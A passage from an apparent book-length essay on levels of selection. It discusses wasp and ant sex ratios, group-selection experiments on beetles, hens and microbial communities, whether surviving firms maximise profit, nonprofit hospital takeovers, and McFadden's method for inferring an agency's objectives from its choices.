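To see why two mothers settle at 1/4 sons, suppose each has 20 offspring. A mother scores one point for each daughter and one for each female that her sons mate with. If both have 5 sons and 15 daughters, each scores 15 for her daughters and 15 for her sons' half of the 30 matings, a total of 30. If one mother switches to 4 sons, she scores 16 + (4/9 × 31), and if she switches to 6, she scores 14 + (6/11 × 29). Both totals are about 29.8, so she does slightly worse either way.

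The patch would send out more mated females if it produced fewer males. If one son from each mother were enough to mate with every female, each mother would have 19 daughters and score 38. But if one mother had two sons instead, she would score 18 + (2/3 × 37), or about 42.7. The arrangement that sends out the most mated females isn't stable, because either mother can gain by having another son.

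As more mothers use a patch, the male share would stay at the minimum if the ratio served the patch as a whole. It would stay at a half if mothers were competing in one large, well-mixed population. On Hamilton's theory, it should start near zero and rise.

In several wasps, the share of males rises when more females lay eggs in the same place. *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae. In John Werren's experiments, published in 1980, roughly one in ten offspring was male when a female had a pupa to herself. A second female that laid in the same pupa produced a larger share of sons, especially if her brood was small compared with the first female's. Allen Herre found a similar pattern in fig wasps in Panama, whose young mate inside the fig where they hatch. The share of males was higher in figs that more mothers had entered.

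The fit isn't exact. In wasps, inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to daughters than to sons, which lowers the predicted proportion of sons when two mothers share a fig from 0.25 to about 0.21. Herre also found that species came closer to the best ratio when a fig held the number of mothers they usually encountered. Like our taste for sugar, the wasps' behaviour seems suited to the conditions in which it evolved.

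In 1966 George Williams proposed the sex ratio as a test of group selection. A ratio that served the group should favour females, and he thought the evidence pointed to equal numbers of males and females. The following year Hamilton listed many species with a strong female bias. In Wilson and Sober's terms, the wasps' ratio is a compromise, because patches with more females send out more mated daughters, while mothers with more sons do better inside each patch. An inclusive-fitness theorist would say that each mother is reducing competition among her own sons. Both descriptions give the same formula, so we can't choose between them by counting wasps. But the counts do show that the patch doesn't act as if its only objective were to send out as many mated females as possible.

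### Colonies whose queens mated more than once

To answer Alexander and Sherman, biologists needed colonies that had the same mating habits but differed in relatedness. Some ant populations contain such colonies, because some queens mate with one male and others with several. If a queen has mated with several males, a worker may have half-sisters, who share none of her father's genes. Her relatedness to her brothers doesn't change, because they have no father. The figures below apply when the queen's mates father equal numbers of workers and the queen produces all the males.

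| Queen's mates | Worker's relatedness to a sister | To a brother | To another worker's son | Investment ratio workers favour (females : males) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 : 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 : 1 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.2 : 1 |

If colonies with singly mated queens and colonies with multiply mated queens are both common, each kind should specialise in rearing one sex. Suppose the population as a whole invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males, so that a gram of male is worth 2.5 grams of female. If the queen mated once, a sister is worth 0.75 to a worker and the same weight of brother is worth 0.25 × 2.5, or 0.625, so the workers should rear sisters. If she mated twice, a sister is worth only 0.5, so they should rear brothers. Mating between siblings would favour females across the whole population, but it would not make colonies differ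 according to how many mates the queen had.

Sundström (1994), in *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants*, tested this on the ant *Formica truncorum* in Finland. Most colonies produced mainly one sex, and those whose queen had mated several times produced a significantly larger share of males. Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, then found how workers of a related ant, *Formica exsecta*, bias the sex ratio. The workers eliminated males and raised more queens in colonies whose queen had mated once, but not in colonies whose queen had mated several times.

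For *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008) searched more than 700 studies for tests of this kind. They found only seven species with suitable data on colonies that differed in relatedness because of the queen's mates or because a daughter had replaced the queen. A positive correlation means that colonies invested more in females where workers were more closely related to females than to males.

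| Species | Source of difference | Colonies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formica truncorum* (ant) | queen's mates | 17 | 0.75 |
| *Formica exsecta* (ant) | queen's mates | 42 | 0.52 |
| *Lasius niger* (ant) | queen's mates | 64 | −0.05 |
| *Bombus hypnorum* (bumblebee) | queen's mates | 11 | 0.08 |
| *Halictus rubicundus* (sweat bee) | queen replaced | 47 | 0.79 |
| *Augochlorella striata* (sweat bee) | queen replaced | 38 | 0.44 |
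| *Lasioglossum laevissimum* (sweat bee) | queen replaced | 36 | 0.30 |

The average correlation was 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.67. Differences in relatedness therefore accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in sex ratio among colonies. That is high for this field, where the average is 3.6 per cent, but it leaves almost four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The species with the most colonies, *Lasius niger*, showed no effect.

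Meunier and colleagues also compared colonies with different numbers of queens. Extra queens usually make workers less closely related to the females they rear, so these colonies should produce more males. Across 15 species, queen number accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in sex ratio, and the effect was no longer significant after they corrected for possible unpublished studies.

Some of the unexplained variation is probably chance, and some may come from queens resisting their workers' bias towards sisters. A queen who lays almost only male eggs leaves her workers no sisters to favour, and Meunier and colleagues suggest that queens may do this in some colonies and lay mainly female eggs in others. Alexander and Sherman's mechanism also operates in some ants. In ten species where relatives compete for mates or for resources such as nest sites, that competition accounted for 25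 per cent of the variation in sex ratio.

### Worker policing in honeybees

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker gains by laying because her relatedness to her own son is 0.5, compared with 0.25 to a son of the queen. She also gains by destroying other workers' eggs, because honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. If the queen has mated with ten, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is only 0.15. If the queen has mated with one, it is 0.375, and relatedness alone gives workers no reason to destroy each other's eggs.

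In an experiment published in 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put male eggs laid by queens and by workers into honeybee colonies that had a queen. A day later, about 60 per cent of the queen-laid eggs remained, but only about 2 per cent of the worker-laid ones. Visscher's studies of ordinary hives suggest that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

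The honeybee results fit the relatedness figures very well, but they fit other explanations too. The queen also gains if workers destroy her grandsons and rear her sons. The hive as a whole may gain if fewer workers spend time laying eggs.

Species whose queens mate once should help separate these explanations, because relatedness predicts that their workers will tolerate each other's eggs, while the queen's interest and the colony's efficiency predict policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* surveyed 50 species of ants, bees and wasps whose workers have functional ovaries. Workers produced more than half the males in fewer than a tenth of the species, and their share was no higher where relatedness favoured worker reproduction. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks did find the predicted link in a larger comparison of about 90 species, published in 2006. Relatedness probably matters,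 but it can't be the only reason for policing. Workers with a singly mated queen also gain from having fewer males in the nest, and removing worker-laid eggs wastes little because the colony hasn't yet fed the larvae.

These results do not show the colony pursuing a single objective. In *Formica exsecta*, a singly mated queen lays male eggs and her workers then eliminate some of the males, so the final ratio moves towards what suits the workers. In the slave-makers' nests, the queen's ratio prevails. In a honeybee hive, policing benefits the queen and most workers but works against any worker that lays. Someone who treated an *exsecta* colony as a single agent would have to explain why it produces males and then destroys them. Under Gardner and Grafen's theory, a colony can be treated as a single agent only where its members are clones or competition among them has been fully repressed, and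 an *exsecta* nest meets neither condition.

A sex ratio that serves the workers' interests doesn't imply that the colony's other traits do. When a *Formica exsecta* worker brings back food, the queen, the workers and the young of both sexes all benefit. Measuring the colony's foraging therefore wouldn't show whose interests it serves unless we also tracked which larvae got the food.

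## Experiments that select whole groups for a trait

Biologists who study wild ant colonies have to work out from the results what selection favoured. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose which groups leave descendants, so the experimenter knows the selection criterion from the start, but not how the groups will come to meet it.

### Wade's flour beetles

The biologist Michael Wade began such experiments in the 1970s with the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, which lives in and eats flour. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he described putting 16 adults into each vial of flour and counting the adults 37 days later. Each line had 48 of these populations.

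To breed for high numbers, Wade took the population with the most adults and divided it into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply. He did the same with the next largest, and so on until he had 48 new populations. To breed for low numbers, he started with the smallest population. He also kept two control lines, one in which every population founded exactly one successor and another in which he picked the founding populations at random.

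The lines diverged within three or four rounds. After nine, the high line averaged 178 adults and the low line 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Meanwhile, the first control line had fallen from more than 200 adults to about 50. The high line ended with over three times as many beetles as the control but fewer than the populations had at the start, so choosing the largest populations had mostly prevented a decline.

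Wade attributed the decline to selection within populations, and cannibalism probably contributed. Flinn and Campbell found that larvae of this species ate about 12 eggs over four days, adult females seven and adult males two. A beetle that eats another's eggs gets a meal and leaves its own young with fewer competitors, so selection within a population can favour cannibalism even while numbers fall. Inbreeding may also have contributed. If all 16 founders bred each time, nine rounds would make the beetles about as inbred as the offspring of a brother and sister.

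The line with random founding helps explain the fast response. In that line, much of the variation in adult numbers came to be between populations rather than within them. Each group of 16 founders differed genetically from the others by chance, and the differences built up because their descendants stayed together in Wade's vials. Without such differences, the between-group term in the Price equation would be zero, and Wade's choice of populations would have no effect.

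### How the low populations stayed small

Wade's measurements were more complicated than a popular retelling of his experiment suggests. In that retelling, he selected groups of beetles for low numbers, and the beetles responded by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of breeding less.

Wade tested the beetles for nine traits, including fecundity, speed of development and cannibalism. On average, the low line did at least as well as the controls on everything he measured, and its adults ate fewer eggs and larvae, yet it had far fewer adults. The averages hid the explanation, which Wade found by looking at the low populations one at a time. They differed significantly from each other in five of the nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, others developed more slowly, and others laid fewer eggs.

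The retelling therefore describes some of the low populations and leaves out others, including those that did breed less. The measurements also show no sign that adults preferred female larvae. Sinervo (1997) makes a different mistake in the lecture notes *Levels of Selection*, writing that Wade reared beetles at high and low density and kept the groups that stayed productive. In the experiment, every population started with the same number of beetles, and Wade selected on the density it later reached.

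Wade selected only on the number of adults on day 37. Suppose three vials each contain 20 adults on that day. In the first, the females laid few eggs. In the second, they laid hundreds, and the adults ate nearly all of them. In the third, hundreds of young are alive, but they are still larvae or pupae, so they don't count. All three vials meet the criterion equally well, and the counts alone can't distinguish them, but simple changes to the experiment would. If the experimenter removed the adults soon after the eggs were laid, the second vial would fill with beetles and the first would not. The third would fill if left alone for another few weeks.

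An experimenter who hoped to breed restraint might want the first kind of population but not the second. Which kind each population became probably depended largely on the variation its founders happened to carry.

### Hens selected by the cage

Hens in shared cages often peck and sometimes kill one another, so farmers trim their beaks. In 1982 William Muir of Purdue University began breeding White Leghorns to live together more safely. He housed each cock's daughters together in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996).

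Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 per cent in an unselected control line whose hens lived alone and so could not be attacked. Yearly egg production per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237. Most of that increase came from hens living longer, since average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, while the daily rate of laying rose by about 30 per cent.

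Because the control hens were in single cages, better management over the years might have explained some of the improvement. In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) removed this difference in housing by putting selected, unselected and commercial hens with intact beaks into identical 12-hen cages. The selected line still survived better. In another companion paper, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) report that it also lost fewer feathers in shared cages.

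The comparison line in Muir's 1996 paper was unselected, so the paper can't show what breeding from the best individuals does. A well-known version of the story adds a second line, bred from the best layer in each cage, whose hens ended up killing each other. Invented figures show how such breeding could go wrong. Suppose a calm hen lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 30 more by taking extra food, but each of her cage-mates lays 10 fewer as a result.

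| Aggressive hens in a cage of nine | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs per calm hen | Eggs per cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 230 | 190 | 1,750 |
| 5 | 190 | 150 | 1,550 |
| 9 | 150 | – | 1,350 |

In any mixed cage, the best layer is an aggressive hen. A breeder who always chose her would fill the cages with aggressive hens and end up with a quarter fewer eggs. The hen's record includes what she gained from her companions but leaves out the eggs they lost because of her. A breeder who chose the best cage would choose calm hens, even without knowing anything about pecking.

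Reversals like this have happened in other species. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles for a high rate of emigration produced lines that emigrated less. Hens don't always show such a conflict. In one population, ranking cocks by their daughters' records in single cages gave almost the same order as ranking them by the average for group cages, so a hen's effect on her companions can't have mattered much to the ranking.

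Muir's cages held half-sisters, so a hen that injured her cage-mates was harming relatives. Inclusive fitness theory can therefore explain the result as well as group selection can. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* reports an experiment with Japanese quail in which selection increased body weight about ten times as fast in groups of relatives as in randomly assembled groups. Muir might have waited much longer for the same improvement if he had caged unrelated hens together.

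### Selecting whole communities

An experimenter can select a group for a trait that no member shows on its own. In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) describes his earlier experiment with communities of two flour-beetle species. He selected whole communities for a larger or smaller population of one species, or for a higher or lower rate of emigration. The communities responded in all four traits. When he then kept each species alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared.

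He also paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The differences in emigration came back, so any partner of the right species was enough for that trait. The differences in population size did not, because they depended on the particular partner the beetles had evolved with. A researcher who tested the two species separately would have seen no effect of selection.

In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Robert Elias selected entire ecosystems without identifying all the species in them. They grew thale cress in pots and weighed the plants. In one line, they started each new round with soil from the pots with the heaviest plants, and in another, with soil from the pots with the lightest. The seed came from the same stock every time, so any lasting change had to be in the soil. The two lines diverged, and so did pond-water ecosystems that they selected for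 acidity. Weighing the plants couldn't show whether the soil of a heavier plant contained more helpful organisms or fewer harmful ones.

Selecting communities of microbes is often harder than these results suggest. Selection requires heritability, which *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (2026) defines as the slope of a line relating the average trait of offspring to that of their parents. If the slope is zero, choosing good parents does not improve the offspring. Microbial communities tend to have low heritability because cells divide many times in each round, and some species divide faster than others. Suppose two species start in equal numbers, and one doubles ten times in a round while the other doubles nine times. The faster species ends the round with twice as many cells. If each new community starts from a sample of the old one,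 the ratio reaches 32 to 1 after five rounds, so a community chosen for its balance of species soon becomes unbalanced.

Choosing among communities can counteract this drift, but it works better for some targets than others. *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* (Lee, Shou and Park, 2025) models communities of a fast-growing and a slow-growing type. If s is the share of the slow type, growth within a community reduces s at a rate proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the two types are equally common and 0.09 when the slow type makes up 90 per cent. In the model, an experimenter can always reach a low share of the slow type, and can maintain a high share if the communities start there. An intermediate share is hardest to maintain because the fast type's share grows fastest there.

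One remedy is to rebuild the communities by hand. In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) started with 29 random communities of four bacterial species each. They grew them with an industrial pollutant for four days and picked the ten that had broken down the most of it. They then assembled 29 new communities from species similar to those in the winners, in equal proportions. After 18 rounds, the best community broke down more pollutant than the best one in the first round.

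Some species in the selected community broke down the pollutant well. Others did so poorly on their own but improved the community's performance, and some were free-riders that contributed nothing. Most species had hardly changed from their ancestors, so the improvement came mainly from finding a better combination of species. Free-riders survived because the other species performed well enough for the whole community to be selected.

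A failed experiment shows why a randomly selected control is useful. Jigyasa Arora, Margaret Mars Brisbin and Alexander Mikheyev reported in 2020 that they tried to make fruit flies develop faster by selecting the microbes in their food. In each of four rounds, they transferred food from the vials with the fastest-developing flies to new vials and added eggs from the same inbred stock. The flies emerged seven to twelve hours earlier, depending on their diet, but flies whose microbes came from randomly chosen vials sped up just as much. The microbes had evolved, probably by adapting to the food, and the experimenters' selection had made no detectable difference. Without the control, they could easily have attributed the faster development to their selection.

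### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Goodnight lists laboratory studies of group selection on beetles, plants, rats, hens and microbes, all of which found a significant response. The responses were larger than older theory suggested, and he discusses two likely reasons. One is that selection among groups can preserve useful combinations of interacting members, which selection among individuals breaks up. The other is that in the older models, members of the chosen groups mixed before forming new ones, whereas Wade kept each group's descendants together.

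The second advantage may not exist in nature. Beetles could not move between Wade's vials, and he ended every population on schedule. The quail paper lists the conditions that make group selection most effective: little migration, small groups, close relatives within them and no survivors from the groups that fail. It adds that most biologists think this combination is rare in nature. Even if wild beetles evolved by the same mechanisms, selection among their populations could be far weaker than in Wade's experiment.

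Wade chose among his beetle populations every 37 days, roughly one generation, so selection within a population had little time to act between choices. Wild populations may last for many generations, giving cannibals or free-riders much longer to spread.

The experiments were also short. In nine rounds, few useful new mutations were likely to arise, so Wade was probably selecting among genetic variants that his beetles already had. Over hundreds of rounds, the low populations might all have evolved to stay small in the same way, or a new mutation might have produced a way of staying small that had not appeared in any of them.

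## Whether surviving firms are maximising profit

Wade's low beetle populations met his selection criterion in several ways. Firms in a competitive market also face a criterion, because those that keep losing money eventually close, and they too may have more than one way to meet it. The survivors may therefore not be maximising profit, or even behaving as if they were, though many economists have concluded that they must be.

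### Alchian's claim and Friedman's

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive by making positive profits, not the largest possible ones. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also doubted that managers can use "maximise profit" as a guide when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average return and another has a narrower spread of possible results, aiming for maximum profit doesn't determine which to choose.

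Some firms survive by luck. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted. He also borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss has drawn level. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore no evidence of skill until we know how many similar firms started and what risks they took.

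Other firms survive by copying whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up or advertising policy, without knowing whether it caused the success. Some copy badly and happen to improve on the original. Firms also learn by trial and error, but Alchian compares them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without getting any closer to the top of the mound.

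He still thought economists could make predictions. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully says this makes no difference to how many people they hire. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, as economists would predict, even though no firm has changed its behaviour.

Friedman (1953) went further, arguing in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a business behaving as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and expand, whatever actually determines its behaviour. A business that doesn't behave this way will lose resources. He concluded that economists can assume firms maximise expected returns, because the assumption roughly sums up what it takes to survive.

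### Conditions for Friedman's claim

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what must be true for selection to have this effect. One condition is that firms' decision rules last. If a shop hits on the best price by accident this year and misses it next year, its success does not make good pricing more common.

For competition to favour the most profitable firms, those firms must also expand. If two equally large firms earn 10 per cent and 8 per cent a year on their capital and reinvest everything, the first will have about 71 per cent of their combined capital after fifty years. But if the owner of the first spends all its profits, the second will end up 47 times as large as the first, despite earning a lower rate of return throughout.

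Finally, the same rules must stay profitable as the market changes. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that Winter and Richard Nelson built a model in which profit maximisers do take over. In that model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, so the same kind of firm is always the fittest. In a real market, prices depend on which firms have grown. Bakeries that use a lot of butter may be the most profitable while there are few of them, but as they expand they push up the price of butter, and bakeries that use oil may overtake them.

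Nelson and Winter recognised this problem. Blume and Easley had shown in 2002 that only profit maximisers remain if their model market settles down, but that it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. They also point out that selection can't favour profit maximisers if there are none to begin with.

### Dutta and Radner's model

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that maximising profit can itself cause a firm to fail. Their firm has a cash reserve, which at time t is

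Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

where y is the starting reserve, X(t) is everything the firm has earned so far and W(t) is everything it has paid out. Earnings vary at random, and some are losses. The reserve comes from investors' money and past earnings, but the entrepreneur who runs the firm controls it. She can pay out any part of it to the investors or herself at any time, but nobody can put money back. The firm fails when the reserve reaches zero.

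Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all payouts, with later payouts discounted at the market rate of interest. They don't use earnings, because an entrepreneur who maximised discounted earnings would never make a payout.

A pound kept in the reserve helps protect the firm against a run of losses. This protection is worth a lot when the reserve is nearly empty and less as it fills up. At some level, b*, an extra pound in the reserve is worth as much as a pound paid out today. The most profitable policy is to pay out nothing below b* and everything above it, so the reserve never stays above b*. Each time the reserve reaches b*, there is some chance that losses will empty it before it fills up again. The chance may be small, but it keeps recurring, so the firm is certain to fail eventually.

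Suppose a firm earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Dutta and Radner's formulas put b* at about £8.4 million. A second firm has the same earnings and also starts with £8.4 million, but it pays out a steady £800,000 a year for as long as it lasts and keeps the rest. Its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y ÷ s)

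where m is its average earnings, w is its payout and s is the variance of its earnings. With money in millions of pounds, that is 1 − exp(−2 × 0.2 × 8.4 ÷ 4), or 57 per cent. The standard mathematics of such processes also gives each firm's chance of lasting for shorter periods:

| Still in business after | Profit maximiser | Steady payer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 87% | 78% |
| 50 years | 67% | 67% |
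| 100 years | 44% | 61% |
| 200 years | 19% | 58% |
| Forever | 0% | 57% |

The profit maximiser isn't making a mistake, because its expected payouts are worth £20 million at the start, compared with about £13 million for the steady payer. The result can also take a long time to appear. For the first fifty years, the profit maximiser is more likely to survive than the steady payer, and it lasts about 120 years on average. An industry only thirty years old might still consist mostly of profit maximisers.

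In a more general version of the model, the entrepreneur can also choose among projects with different average earnings and risks. A profit maximiser whose reserve is almost empty chooses as if it cared only about survival. When its reserve is full, it takes the project with the highest average earnings, even if that project is very risky. Someone who studied only firms in trouble therefore couldn't tell whether they were maximising profit or their chance of survival.

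### How cautious firms raise money

In Dutta and Radner's model, investors will finance a firm whatever its aims, as long as it offers the market rate of return. Suppose that rate is £1.20 of expected payouts, in today's money, for every £1 invested. A firm that could produce at most £1.20 has to maximise profit to raise any money, but one that could produce up to £1.50 can promise investors £1.20 and use the other 30p to be more cautious.

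In one example, the entrepreneur follows the profit-maximising plan but leaves her own share of the payouts in the firm. After a run of losses that would have emptied a profit maximiser's reserve, her firm may still have cash. If it pays out less than it earns on average from then on, it has a chance of surviving forever.

New firms don't change the outcome. If ten firms of each kind in the table start up every year, the number of profit maximisers will level off at about 1,200, when old ones fail as fast as new ones start. But nearly six of the ten steady payers that start each year will never fail, so their number will keep growing until they make up almost all the firms in business.

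### Which assumptions carry the result

The answer depends most on how profit is defined. Dutta and Radner accept that if profit meant earnings, as it does in Nelson and Winter's work, fully rational profit maximisers would survive, because such firms would never reduce their reserves by paying their owners.

A second assumption is that the firm cannot easily raise new money after a run of losses. If refinancing is cheap enough, the owners will rescue a profit maximiser each time. Dutta and Radner reply that refinancing may cost more with every crisis, until closing the firm is the better choice. A third assumption is that the most productive firm cannot be copied instantly and without limit. Otherwise, investors would put all their money into profit-maximising copies, and cautious firms would get none.

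The model leaves out takeovers, which could weaken the result considerably. A steady payer that survives keeps accumulating cash, and a buyer could take control of the firm and pay the cash out. Dutta and Radner think the threat of a takeover might limit these reserves without eliminating them, depending on how much a takeover costs. The model also leaves out competition for customers. Their early work on competition suggested that other firms can survive against profit maximisers, and that profit maximisers can also have some chance of surviving.

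Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Friedman's assumption might then be wrong about most firms but still describe the ones that hold most of the economy's capital.

### Football clubs that want to win

Firms that pursue something besides profit can even earn more than firms that pursue profit alone. Arrondel, Duhautois and Laslier found this in *Profit Versus Win Maximization in a League*, using a simple model of competition like that in European football leagues. In equilibrium, when each club made the best choice for its own aims given what the others did, clubs that valued sporting success as well as profit made more profit than clubs that valued only profit.

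An invented example shows how this can happen. Two clubs each decide how many star players to sign. Wages rise with the total number they sign, so each star brings a club a profit of 12 minus that total.

| | Stars signed by A | Stars signed by B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A also wants to win | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both also want to win | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

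In the second row, A values each star at 3 more than the profit that star brings, so it signs more stars than a pure profit maximiser would. B knows this and cuts back to three, because a fourth would reduce its profit from 9 to 8. With B signing only three, A could earn slightly more by signing five stars instead of six. But if A were a club that did so, B would expect it and sign more stars itself. A's desire to win raises its profit because B expects A to sign many stars and therefore signs fewer.

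The advantage disappears if B also wants to win, since both clubs then overspend. It also depends on B knowing what A wants, or learning it over several seasons. But if a league's less profitable clubs kept going bankrupt, clubs like A could outlast clubs like B, and someone who inferred the survivors' aims from their accounts would get them wrong. To find out what real clubs want, researchers have to estimate it from the clubs' decisions.

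### Organisations without owners

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of its shares and replace the managers. *How organizations adapt*, an essay on organisational change, argues that market selection works poorly on nonprofits and government agencies because they are largely outside the market. This is less true of nonprofit hospitals, many of which charge patients, compete with for-profit hospitals and close if they run out of money. Other hospital systems can also take them over, which gives control to the buyer's board without any sale of shares.

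In *Control Without Ownership* (2025, revised 2026), Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios measured how often American hospitals are acquired. Hospital systems acquire 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits is 2 percentage points lower. Among hospitals with poor financial results, nonprofits are half as likely as for-profits to change hands.

Takeovers threaten nonprofit managers, because chief executives and directors leave in much greater numbers after one. But Lewellen and colleagues found no relation between a nonprofit's chance of being taken over and its nonfinancial performance, such as the quality of its services or the amount of charity care it provides. The threat therefore encourages managers to avoid losses without encouraging them to keep to the mission. On this evidence, a nonprofit hospital that stops treating poor patients free of charge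 is no more likely to be taken over than one with equally healthy accounts that continues to treat them.

Pay has a similar effect. Chief executives of nonprofit hospitals earn more when profits rise, but not when service quality or charity care improves. Lewellen and colleagues note that this may be sensible, because quality is hard to measure and strong rewards for the parts that boards can measure might lead managers to neglect the rest.

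The main outside check on the mission is legal. State attorneys general are responsible for ensuring that nonprofits' activities match their stated missions, and in many states they must approve acquisitions. But according to a 2004 survey that Lewellen and colleagues cite, more than half of the states' offices had fewer than four staff overseeing all the state's nonprofits. Hospitals must also show that they benefit the community to keep their federal tax exemption. Donors can withdraw their money, and many staff may believe in the mission. Lewellen and colleagues didn't measure the effect of staff beliefs, and they warn that nonprofits that depend more on donations may be different.

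Stricter legal oversight also appears to reduce takeovers of nonprofit hospitals, and to account for more than half of the gap in takeovers between nonprofits and for-profits. Lewellen and colleagues found this both when they compared hospitals in local markets that cross state borders, where the rules differ, and when they looked at what happened within a state after the attorney general's political party changed. The reduction was the same whether a hospital was performing well or badly, and some poorly performing hospitals closed as a result.

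## Estimating an organisation's objective from its decisions

We may be able to infer what a football club or a nonprofit hospital wants from its decisions, though not from its survival. A record of decisions is consistent with any objective until we add assumptions. Economists who estimate objectives usually assume that they know which options the organisation had, that its managers judged the consequences reasonably well, and that its goal didn't change during the period. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the estimate can be precise even though nobody has the estimated goal.

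### Freeway routes in California

In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975), the economist Daniel McFadden studied the California Division of Highways, which chose the routes of the state's freeways. He developed a way to infer from an organisation's choices a rule that it behaves as if it were following. The division could act according to this as-if objective without any of its engineers having it in mind.

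For each freeway, the analyst lists the possible routes and their features, such as cost and the number of homes in the way. The probability that the agency chooses route i is then

P(i) = exp(β·xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

Here xᵢ contains the features of route i, β contains the weights on those features, and β·xᵢ is the route's score. The sum runs over all the routes on the list. A route with a higher score is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be, because the engineers may know things about it that the analyst doesn't. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on earlier work in psychology for such models, and that he used them in 1971 to study how people travelled in Pittsburgh.

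In this invented example, the weights are −0.05 for each million dollars, −0.4 for each hundred homes demolished and −1 if the local council objects:

| Route | Cost ($ million) | Homes demolished | Council objects? | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60 | 100 | no | −3.4 | 41% |
| Town | 40 | 400 | no | −3.6 | 34% |
| Hill | 50 | 100 | yes | −3.9 | 25% |

The analyst knows the choices and has to estimate the weights. A computer tries many sets of weights and keeps the one that makes the agency's actual choices, taken together, most probable. The method needs a long series of decisions, because almost any weights could explain a single freeway choice.

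The ratios between the weights are the agency's implicit values. In the example, the division would pay $8 million (0.4 ÷ 0.05) to save a hundred homes, or $80,000 a home, and $20 million to avoid a council's objection. If all three weights were ten times as large, the division would still value a home at $80,000, but it would choose the river route 88 per cent of the time. Large weights may mean that the agency follows its rule consistently, or that the analyst has left out very little that matters to the agency.

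A feature that every route shares has no effect on the probabilities. If all three routes connect the same two towns equally well, the connection raises their scores by the same amount. We therefore can't estimate from the choice of route how much the division values the connection, even if it is the whole reason for building the freeway.

In the companion article, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the division's records to find out which form of cost-benefit calculation the division used, how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced its choices. An analyst can use the formula to test such questions, for example by checking whether the net benefit of a route (benefits minus costs) predicts the choices better than the ratio of benefits to costs. To look for political influence, the analyst can add the council's objection to the features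 and see whether the predictions improve.

### How the list of options affects the weights

The ratio of any two routes' probabilities in McFadden's formula depends only on those two routes. This resembles Arrow's condition that a group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third, and it can make the estimates misleading when two routes are nearly the same. Suppose the division is equally likely to build along the river or over the hill, and the analyst lists a second river route a few metres from the first. If the scores don't change, the formula gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the chance of a river freeway rises from a half to two-thirds. If the division still chooses the river half the time, the computer has to lower the river routes' scores by about 0.7 to fit the data. With the weights above, the division would then appear willing to pay $14 million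 to avoid building near water.

Options can also disappear before anyone records them. If engineers discard every route that costs more than $80 million and then choose among the rest for other reasons, cost will seem to matter little to them. Route studies in California often took at least four years and involved the local communities. Engineers could move a route during the study to satisfy a council, and the final list would then show a route with no objection. An analyst might conclude that councils had little influence in the cases where they had the most.

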